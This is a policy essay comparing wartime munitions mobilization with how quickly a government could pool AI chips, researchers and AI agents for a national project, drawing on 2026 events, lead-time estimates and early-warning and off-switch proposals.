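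The French army also bought 50,000 shells for delivery in 2029 and 2030, a sixth of the 300,000 the factory could make in those two years at full capacity. The agency expects the factory to supply partner countries as well, but KNDS will need more orders to keep it busy.

The table separates these different kinds of figures.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| EU: one million rounds by March 2024 | Promised deliveries |
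| EU: about 524,000 rounds by March 2024 | Expected deliveries, as of January 2024 |
| EU: two million shells a year by the end of 2025 | Capacity goal |
| KNDS: 60,000 shells in 2025 | Output |
| KNDS: 150,000 shells a year by 2029 | Capacity on order |
| French army: 50,000 shells in 2029–2030 | Firm order |

### Rheinmetall's smaller plan

On November 27, 2026, Rheinmetall cut its target for future shell output from 1.5 million a year to about one million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026). The lower target does not show that current production fell.

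Rheinmetall cut its 2030 sales forecast at the same time, from about €50 billion to €33–37 billion. Dow Jones' *Arms Maker Rheinmetall Slashes Midterm Forecasts After Order Setbacks* (2026) links the cut to a canceled frigate order and delays in buying combat vehicles, so the cut is weak evidence that demand for shells collapsed.

An earlier sign of trouble with ammunition came on November 4, when Rheinmetall told investors it was revising its forecast for the year, partly because of likely delays in the acceptance of artillery ammunition (*Anpassung der Gesamtjahreserwartung aufgrund wahrscheinlicher Verzögerungen bei der Beauftragung für das Boxer-Projekt*, 2026). Buyers normally test samples from each batch before accepting it, so a factory can finish shells on time and still deliver them late.

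### Production in Ukraine

Ukraine now makes more than half of the artillery shells it fires, according to Rheinmetall's chief executive, Armin Papperger. Militarnyi's *Domestic Production Supplies Over 50% of Ukraine’s Artillery Shells* (2026) reports his estimate that Ukrainian forces use 1–1.3 million shells a year, which would put domestic production above 500,000. The American rate in March 2026 was lower, at 432,000 a year. But the Ukrainian figure may include shell sizes that the American figure does not, and many Ukrainian-made shells have a short or medium range.

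Papperger's estimate is also a poor guide to how many shells Ukraine needs, because shortages limit how many its gunners can fire. An artillery officer in the Azov Brigade told Militarnyi in August 2026 that destroying a target normally takes 8–12 rounds. His unit was short of ammunition and was firing five or six, enough only for suppression. If governments set production targets by recent use, they could mistake this rationing for low demand.

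### Why expansion took so long

Years of low spending explain why output started so low. *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the armed services often cut ammunition to pay for ships, aircraft and vehicles. Ammunition sits in storage unless there is a war, while a ship is visible and useful for decades. Spare capacity also looks wasteful in peacetime, and Mark Cancian, who led the 2020 study of industrial mobilization, told Federal News Network (2026) that the government had organized the industry to be efficient at peacetime rates.

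Short contracts made companies reluctant to expand. According to the Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*, Pentagon officials admit that their short-term orders left firms unsure whether the work would continue. Late budgets add to the problem. "If you can't get a budget on time, you can't write a contract," General Charles Brown, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in remarks reported by The Cipher Brief.

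Officials have since offered some missile makers purchase commitments of up to seven years, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* Similar commitments before 2022 might have kept more shell capacity open. A shortage of money does little to explain what happened afterward, because Congress provided extra funds outside the normal budget and the Army spent $4.5 billion on 155 mm production between February 2022 and September 2025.

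Explosives were a weakness because the United States had not made TNT since 1986 and had been buying it from Ukraine and Russia. After losing both suppliers, the Army turned to companies in South America, Australia and Asia and secured money for new American plants. It also planned a nitrocellulose facility in Virginia. Explosives do not seem to have limited shell production in March 2026, because the metal-parts plants were making less than half the shell bodies the Army wanted. But an M795 holds about 24 pounds of explosive, so making 100,000 shells a month would take about 1,200 tons a month. If the Army fixes the shortage of metal parts, TNT could easily become the next bottleneck.

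Dependence on a few suppliers probably did more damage. General Dynamics was responsible for three of the four metal-parts plants and 85 percent of their planned output. One of its plants met its target, so the company's competence can't be the whole explanation. When the others fell behind, the Army had few other suppliers to use.

Peacetime rules are a less convincing explanation for the American delay. The Army avoided a competition and placed the Mesquite order nine months after the invasion. Specifications did prevent the Army from using the plant's parts, but lowering those specifications would have been dangerous because a defective shell can explode inside a gun.

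Management matters more in this case. The Army knew by June 2023 that the project was missing milestones, but did not stop work for another 26 months. One missed milestone was a good reason to start looking for replacement machinery, even though it did not prove that the existing machinery would fail. Starting the search then might have brought working production lines forward by a year or more.

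### A target without an overall plan

In November 2026 GAO's *DOD Munitions* reported that the Pentagon had no overarching plan linking ammunition production and funding to the armed forces' needs, had no office in charge of improving stocks, and did not regularly check its central ammunition records against those of the services. Pentagon officials largely agreed with GAO's recommendations, according to *The military lacks an 'overarching plan' to improve munition stockpiles* (Lawrence 2026).

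The Army increased production of 155 mm shells in response to shortages made worse by aid to Ukraine and other countries, but it did not base the increase on the Pentagon's total ammunition requirement. GAO cited this as an example of reacting to events, which it warned could lead the services to buy more of some munitions than they need.

With an overall plan, officials might have seen earlier that the capacity to fill shells was outpacing the supply of shell bodies. A plan might also have helped them decide whether 100,000 shells a month was the right goal, though it would not have made the Mesquite machinery work. But the Army could not reasonably have waited for a complete plan in 2022. More shells were clearly needed, as more powder and explosives had been in 1940, and officials could have refined the target while companies ordered machinery.

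### Asking the carmakers again

Senior defense officials also held talks with General Motors and Ford about making weapons and other military supplies. Reuters' *Pentagon approaches automakers, manufacturers to boost weapons production, WSJ reports* (2026) said in April that these preliminary discussions had begun before the war with Iran. Officials asked whether manufacturers could shift quickly to defense work if the usual contractors needed help.

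In June 2026, General Motors agreed with Lockheed Martin to explore ways to speed up weapons production, a step that comes well before a firm order. Bloomberg Government's *GM Held Talks With RTX, L3Harris on Boosting Munitions Output* (2026) reported that GM was discussing similar work with other firms. These contractors are better known for missiles and military electronics, although shell bodies would be a sensible place to start, since converted factories made them in large numbers in the Second World War.

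## Redirecting AI computing power compared with converting factories

Computer chips are easier to redirect than car factories. Carmakers needed different tools and layouts before most of their plants could make weapons, but chips used to choose which advertisements people see can also train an AI model. A government that wanted more computing power for an urgent AI project could therefore get some without building anything. For more than existing chips can provide, it would need new chips, buildings and power plants, which take years to build.

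### The legal order

The US government's most obvious tool for reassigning chips is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the act's main section contains two powers, the first of which puts government orders ahead of all others. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. If applied to a cloud company, which rents out computing time, it would move the government's work to the front of the queue.

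The second, broader power lets the president make a company accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary. Officials used it to ration metals during the Korean War but have rarely allocated goods this way since, so courts have hardly tested its limits.

Lawyers disagree about whether the government can demand a product that a company does not already make. This legal uncertainty is a serious obstacle to forcing an AI company to retrain a model without its safety restrictions. It should matter less for redirecting computing power, because cloud companies already sell computing time.

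The Defense Production Act does not let the government seize a data center. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953.

The rest of the act also expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved its next expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that during a lapse, agencies can't put priority ratings on new contracts, although they can arguably place rated orders under some existing ones. The same stopgap law generally bars the Defense Department from using its funds to start new programs or raise production rates, according to the committee's *Division A*. A Pentagon crash program that autumn would probably have needed a new vote in Congress.

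### Two uses of pressure in 2026

On Tuesday, February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude AI models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to allow unrestricted use. He also threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, which would force military contractors to cut ties with it.

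After the three-day deadline, the Pentagon applied the supply-chain label, and the two sides were still fighting over it in court that autumn. Rozenshtein thought a company that received a formal order under the act would probably obey under protest, since disobeying is a crime, and ask a judge to suspend the order. A judge can sometimes do that within days.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support. Stretching the act in one dispute may make it harder to renew before the next emergency.

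The government got a much faster result in June by using export controls. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

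Commerce ended the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, nineteen days after shutting it off. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law and reported doubts about its legality, but those doubts did not delay compliance.

But Anthropic only had to switch something off. Likewise, in 1942 the government stopped car production much faster than it could increase tank production. An order to hand over chips would fall somewhere in between, because their owner would have to stop its customers' work and the new user would have to start its own.

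### Customers, data and security

Officials would need to deal with only a few owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies.

Reassigning small amounts of compute to new users takes hours or days. Google Cloud customers can reserve up to about a thousand chips with three days' notice or less, according to Epoch AI.

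Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports a much larger transfer, in which Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center belonging to its competitor xAI, and part of a second one. Anthropic's compute spending rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third, so a company with enough money can obtain a lot more compute in six months. Some of that increase may reflect higher prices. xAI was also a willing seller, whereas a government would be taking chips from customers who wanted to keep them, at a time when rental prices had risen about 30 percent in a year.

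The next step is to copy the model and its data. A model with two trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at two bytes each, would take up four terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy in under an hour. Ten petabytes of training data would take about nine days at 100 gigabits a second. Adapting the software could take longer, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips need different code. Anthropic already uses all three, but a developer used to only one would have more work.

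The time needed to improve security is the hardest to estimate. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five levels of protection, which should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Resisting a foreign intelligence service would require stronger protection. Los Alamos had trouble clearing its staff quickly even with wartime powers. Security would probably be the longest step if officials insisted on finishing it first, but it need not delay the project if they let work start with weaker protection.

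A reasonable guess is that a government could reassign its first large block of chips within weeks and have a pooled project working within a few months. No government has tried this on a national scale.

### How much pooling would add

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. A single project that took all of that compute would have 3.3 to 5 times as much as those three companies used (1 ÷ 0.3 and 1 ÷ 0.2).

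No government could take all of this computing power. The table below works through an example in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same processing power. It starts from Epoch's estimate of 16 million in operation worldwide and assumes that the three companies used 3.5 million.

| Compute available to the project | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the three companies' compute |
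|---|---|---|
| What the three companies already used | 3.5 million | 1 |
| All AI chips operating in the world | 16 million | 4.6 |
| Chips owned by the five largest US owners and xAI | About 12 million | 3.4 |
| The same, but leaving other users half of what they had | About 7.8 million | 2.2 |

The project would certainly have to leave some computing power with other users, though the figure of half is only an assumption. About half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud business, and Meta uses much of its compute to recommend posts and advertisements. The five companies also have data centers abroad, where other governments could object. The chips are of different makes and at different sites, so a single training run could not easily use them all.

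OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year through 2025. At that rate, a 2.2-fold increase equals about seven months of growth, and a 4.6-fold increase equals about thirteen. Berg and Ho (2025) similarly estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that pooling alone would bring larger training runs forward by about a year.

The gain also shrinks as the leading companies take a larger share. Epoch gives the example of two companies that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. After two and a half years they would have about 40 percent, so taking all of the world's compute would multiply theirs by 2.5 instead of 5. A government that waits would get a larger pool, but a smaller share of it would be new to the leading developers.

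### New chips, buildings and power

Epoch AI's estimates of how long it takes to add compute depend on the size of the investment. The estimates date from when Colossus 1 was the largest AI supercomputer.

| Main step | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
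| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Data center construction times vary widely. xAI built Colossus 1, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, whereas Epoch expected Meta's much larger Hyperion site to take four or five years. Installing the chips has become quicker. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to put delivered chips into paid use in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

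Chip factories face long waits for tools, as war plants did in 1940. New production equipment, much of it from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the factory's staff then have to install it and learn to make chips with few defects.

Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. A priority rating could move a project ahead of other buyers waiting for turbines, but it would not produce more turbines, just as top ratings did not produce more steel in 1942.

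Epoch argues that these delays will slow the growth of AI. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the lead time, and investors will want to see what one round of spending earns before paying for the next. If past trends continued, a single developer might have $1 trillion of compute around 2030, but with longer lead times Epoch estimates this would happen around 2035.

The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for compute in a single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the computing power of chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. This is weak evidence against the argument, because data centers that opened in 2026 resulted from decisions made at least a year earlier.

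The argument also applies less to a crash program than to a company. A government can order the next data center, power plant and chip factory together, before it knows whether the first investment has paid off, as Groves did with the uranium plants. It could avoid the waits between rounds of investment, though it would still have to wait for each factory to be built.

### Epoch AI's estimate for a national project

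Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a US national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That was about 500 times the largest run to date, and they thought it would be roughly two years ahead of the trend. They assumed that the government would pool private compute and that investment would match NASA's peak share of the economy during Apollo, or about $244 billion a year. The project would use 27 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, with each chip doing 40 percent of the work it could do in theory:

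27 million chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁹

Their calculations gave 1.2 × 10²⁹ based on spending and 3 × 10²⁹ based on chip sales. Several of the assumptions look different now.

| Assumption in July 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| $244 billion a year | AI investment worldwide approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 |
| 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 | About 20 million already sold worldwide by the end of 2025, after the total tripled in a year |
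| 7.4 gigawatts of power at one site | OpenAI alone forecasts more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, across its data centers |

The assumptions about money and chips now look cautious. But this also means public money would make less difference than it did for atomic research, which had received very little funding before the Manhattan Project. An Apollo-sized budget for AI would add only about a quarter to what companies already invest.

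Time is now the larger problem. A 100-day run ending on December 31, 2027, would have to begin around September 22. If the government approved the project in December 2026, it would have about nine months to prepare, which is less time than it usually takes to build a large data center. It would therefore have to use sites that already existed or were under construction, so the project would consist mostly of reassigning compute.

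Berg and Ho point to other possible delays. Developers normally do smaller trial runs before a large run, which may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. A war over Taiwan could both prompt the project and cut off its supply of chips. They also suggest that the government could use the Defense Production Act to requisition electricity from nearby power plants. Without the authority to requisition, officials would have to rely on the untested authority to allocate resources or find another law.

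### If AI could do the building

Advanced AI might shorten construction times. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from Forethought, argues that physical production will speed up after AI research does, and more slowly at first. Developers can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as they have trained it, but factories would need years to make millions of robots.

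One forecast has three stages. First, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold. Next, robots build more robots, and their number initially doubles in about a year. Finally, the number of very small machines might double in days or weeks.

The tenfold figure multiplies three guesses: workers become twice as productive, organizations become three times as productive, and twice as many people do manual work. The product seems too high for the first few years, because a better-directed worker still needs a machine to operate, and in 1940 machine tools were scarcer than workers.

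A model of the American economy divided into 71 industries supports this doubt. It assumes that robots and AI do all the work using today's methods, and that people keep their present living standards. If plants run as they do now, energy output takes more than four years to double. Running every plant around the clock shortens this to 2.4 years, but realistic construction times lengthen it again to about four years. Energy output therefore could not double within two years of full automation, though the second doubling takes about half as long as the first.

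Converting existing buildings and machinery saves at most a few months in this model. People still need most of what those buildings and machines produce, and much of the remaining stock is housing. Chips are unusual because their owners can give them a new task without rebuilding them.

A single AI project would not need the country's energy output to double. Berg and Ho calculate that expanding a planned site in Abilene, Texas, to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2 percent of the state's generating capacity. Energy would become a tighter limit if the government wanted to keep multiplying compute for several years.

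### Would the government take over the companies?

Many people imagine a national AI project as a government takeover. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), which criticizes comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, notes that a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 and that the Secretary of Energy called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. Some people who favor public ownership do not want to move faster. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for it because oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology.

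Skeptics think full nationalization is unlikely. Several of the companies are worth more than $1 trillion each, and AI research at Google and Meta is closely tied to the rest of their businesses. Shareholders would go to court, and many officials believe private competition is why the United States leads in AI. The government could also get most of what it wants without owning the companies, by setting security rules, limiting who may use a model or directing computing power to its own work.

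The best-known argument that the government will move quickly comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He predicts a government project by 2027 or 2028, once officials believe that AI much smarter than people is close. He mainly compares this to March 2020, when most American leaders went from dismissing COVID-19 to shutting down the country within weeks, and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars.

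The two sides are closer than they first appear. Aschenbrenner expects the companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily and to work with the government much as Boeing works with the Pentagon, without the government owning them outright. The two sides mainly disagree about how alarmed officials will become, because objections about cost and property rights would matter less in an emergency.

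The COVID-19 comparison is good evidence that Congress can approve money quickly. It is weaker evidence about how quickly the project itself could be completed, since the vaccines depended on years of earlier research and still took most of a year. The events of 2026 fit the skeptics' view somewhat better. Officials worried about AI acted within days, but they used narrow legal tools and did not change ownership.

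Belfield proposes a slower route, in which the United States and its allies would begin with a pilot project, increase investment gradually and later absorb other projects. He says building such institutions may take years or decades. That would be too slow for an emergency, but a pilot could settle questions about security and access beforehand.

Officials could reassign the chips before any nationalization by directing cloud companies to give the project priority. Congress and the courts could argue over ownership and compensation in the meantime, much as wartime laboratories started work before signing final contracts.

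## Moving AI researchers, and how mobilization times compare with AI progress

Chips can be reassigned within weeks, but a project also needs people who know how to use them. In 1940 the organizers of American radar research had to persuade nuclear physicists to change fields. The leading AI experts already work in the field, mostly for a few companies, so a national project would need them to change employers or do their existing work for the government.

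### Pay, clearance and willingness

These experts would not need retraining, but much of what they know is unpublished. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers." An academic hired from outside would lack this kind of information, so a project could not easily replace company researchers who refused to join.

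The government would struggle to match AI researchers' pay. The top salary on the ordinary federal scale was $195,200 in 2025. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, more than 500 times that salary. Altman was complaining about a rival, and few people receive such offers. The government could avoid the problem by contracting with AI companies instead of hiring their employees, much as OSRD paid universities for research during the war.

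Security clearance would still take time. In late 2024 an American Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, and normally only citizens can get one. Among top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, about 38 percent had earned their first degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Some of those from China have probably become citizens, but a citizens-only rule could still exclude many of the best researchers from a project.

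Some researchers might refuse to take part. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its contracts first, but this power excludes contracts of employment, so officials could use it to claim a company's chips but not to make its researchers work. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage, and the company decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft before he returned within five days. AI researchers can evidently move as a group very quickly, but this depends on their willingness to go.

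The UK AI Security Institute is the best-known example of a government body that hired AI experts quickly. In June 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth took charge of the task force that became the institute. He later wrote that his department had only one full-time researcher working on the most advanced AI at the time. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff, including senior people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

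That took eleven months, whereas the wartime Radiation Laboratory had about 30 physicists within two months of finding a site. The institute was recruiting in peacetime, though. It also mainly tests other organizations' models, and training a leading model would take many more people.

### AI agents as research labor

AI agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing code and running experiments. If they can do much of the research, whoever has the best models and enough chips also has a research workforce, and avoids the housing shortages and draft deferments that slowed Los Alamos.

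METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence that agents already speed up research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that scores on a combined benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

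The estimate depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

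In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and an internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. In late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, which is hard to reconcile with the October report.

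Both findings could be right, since they concern different companies and different measures. METR was an outside reviewer and saw a great deal of internal data, but readers can't check the redacted evidence. DeepMind was assessing itself. Some acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, but the public evidence does not show that the whole industry is moving twice as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why even doubling the pace of AI progress would require a much larger increase in research labor. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better methods. If each source contributes half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since (1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 1) = 2.

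Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

Tripling the rate would take nine times as much labor if experiment compute stayed the same. Cotra's range is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic employees have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

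Other estimates are lower. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that overall progress would double if researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up labor fourfold would make progress 1.75 times as fast. The numbers are uncertain, but all three imply that extra labor brings limited gains when compute for experiments does not grow with it.

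A government that pooled private chips could run more agents and more experiments. In the earlier example, a project that left other users half of their compute had 2.2 times as much as the three leading developers. If that let it run 2.2 times as many agents and experiments, methods would improve 2.2 times as fast under Cotra's simple model. If it used the extra chips only for agents, methods would improve √2.2, or about 1.5, times as fast. Both figures are probably too high, because ten copies working side by side achieve less than one researcher working ten times as fast.

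Agents are also weaker where research requires judgment. In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, agents are better substitutes for programmers and junior researchers than for the people who decide what to study. Los Alamos found senior scientists easier to get than junior ones. A modern project might need fewer people overall, but each senior researcher who refused would be a greater loss.

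The project would also need the companies' best models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who notes that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. A government that obtained the chips without these models would have a weaker research workforce than the companies had. AI agents therefore ease the shortage of people mainly for whoever already has the companies' cooperation.

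### Lead times counted in doublings

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(L/3.6) during a mobilization with a lead time of L months.

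| Interval | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victory Program, request to finished estimate | 5 | 1.5 | Nearly 3 times |
| Operation Warp Speed, launch to first authorization | 7 | 2 | 4 times |
| Knudsen's estimate for mobilizing industry | 18 | 5 | 32 times |
| Groves's appointment to the first atomic test | 34 | 9 | About 700 times |

The best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work, after 18 months, and roughly nine working years after 34 months.

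These figures assume that the trend continues, which it may not. If the doubling time lengthened to 7.2 months, 18 months would contain two and a half doublings instead of five, and growth would be less than sixfold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But over 34 months, a 10 percent error either way would put the growth anywhere from about 380 to 1,400 times.

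The individual measurements are less certain than the trend. In January, METR (2026) stressed that its estimate for one model, about 4 hours 49 minutes, had a confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. Doublings also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that models progressed from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

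A 27-hour time horizon also does not mean a model can do every job that takes a person 27 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks have clear instructions and success criteria, and the people who set the comparison times know as little about the project as a new hire would.

Time horizons for ordinary work can be much shorter than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates a METR-style time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, at an 80 percent success rate, and compares it with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies real-world horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have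 been impossible.

A time horizon also doesn't measure how dangerous or powerful a model is. A model could do great harm in a short task, and one that can complete months of programming might have no access to anything important. A government therefore can't use the number of doublings in a program's lead time to predict how much danger it will face when the program finishes.

The comparison is still useful for planning. A program designed around the models available in its first month could be out of date before it delivered anything. A requirements study as long as the Victory Program would last for one or two doublings. An AI program could start from rough figures, as the Army did with its first ammunition plants, and secure chips, electricity and staff before deciding exactly which models to run.

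### What a government could finish in time

The lead times below come from cases and estimates described earlier.

| Aim | Rough lead time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off access to a company's model | Same day, in June 2026 | 0 |
| Reassigning a first large block of chips | Weeks | Under 1 |
| Getting a pooled project working | A few months | About 1 |
| Clearing new staff for Top Secret work | 8 months | 2 |
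| Hiring 30 technical staff, as Britain did | 11 months | 3 |
| Building a $3 billion data center | 1–2 years | 3–7 |
| Training new scientists, as after Sputnik | Nearly 5 years | 16 |
| Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years | 13–17 |

Only the first three aims are achievable within a few months, because they use models, chips and people that already exist. Security is partly achievable in that time, since a company can restrict access to a model at once but needs much longer to protect it from a foreign intelligence service. New chip factories and newly trained experts would help only if the emergency lasted for years or the government had started years earlier.

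Stopping one company is much easier than stopping AI development everywhere. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to prepare for a worldwide halt before they agree that one is necessary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction a likely result of the present course. Their "Off Switch" would be the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to monitor AI development and stop it on demand. Without such preparation, a country could halt its own companies quickly but be unable to tell whether other countries had halted theirs.

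Barnett and Scher concede that their plan would be hard to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. They rate its risk of locking in a harmful political order as medium, lower than for a US national project. That risk matters because a system that could stop dangerous AI projects could also let governments suppress projects they merely disliked. They also leave open how long a country would need to make its own chips or build a data center, which would affect how long a halt could last if that country refused to join.

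A quick response also depends on early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published this view on November 5, nearly four months later, by which time about one doubling would have passed.

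*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to shorten this delay inside a government AI project. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after set increases in compute, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a predefined list. The reporting thresholds would be well below those for pausing work, so leaders would have time to act. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modeled on CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for such reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

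Preparation could save more time on staffing than on anything else. The government could take eight months off the lead time of any project that required clearances by clearing a few hundred company researchers in advance. It could also agree in advance with their employers on pay and release. Both measures would cost little compared with a chip factory. However, officials would have to update their lists often as people changed jobs, and some researchers might still refuse when called.

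Other preparations carry more risk. A government that builds data centers or chip factories for an emergency may find that it ordered the wrong equipment, or that companies would have built them anyway. Preparing openly for a national AI project could also lead other countries to speed up their own projects, and Barnett and Scher list an arms race among the main drawbacks of such a project. Clearances and warning channels are easier to justify because a government could use them whether it decided to speed up AI development or stop it.
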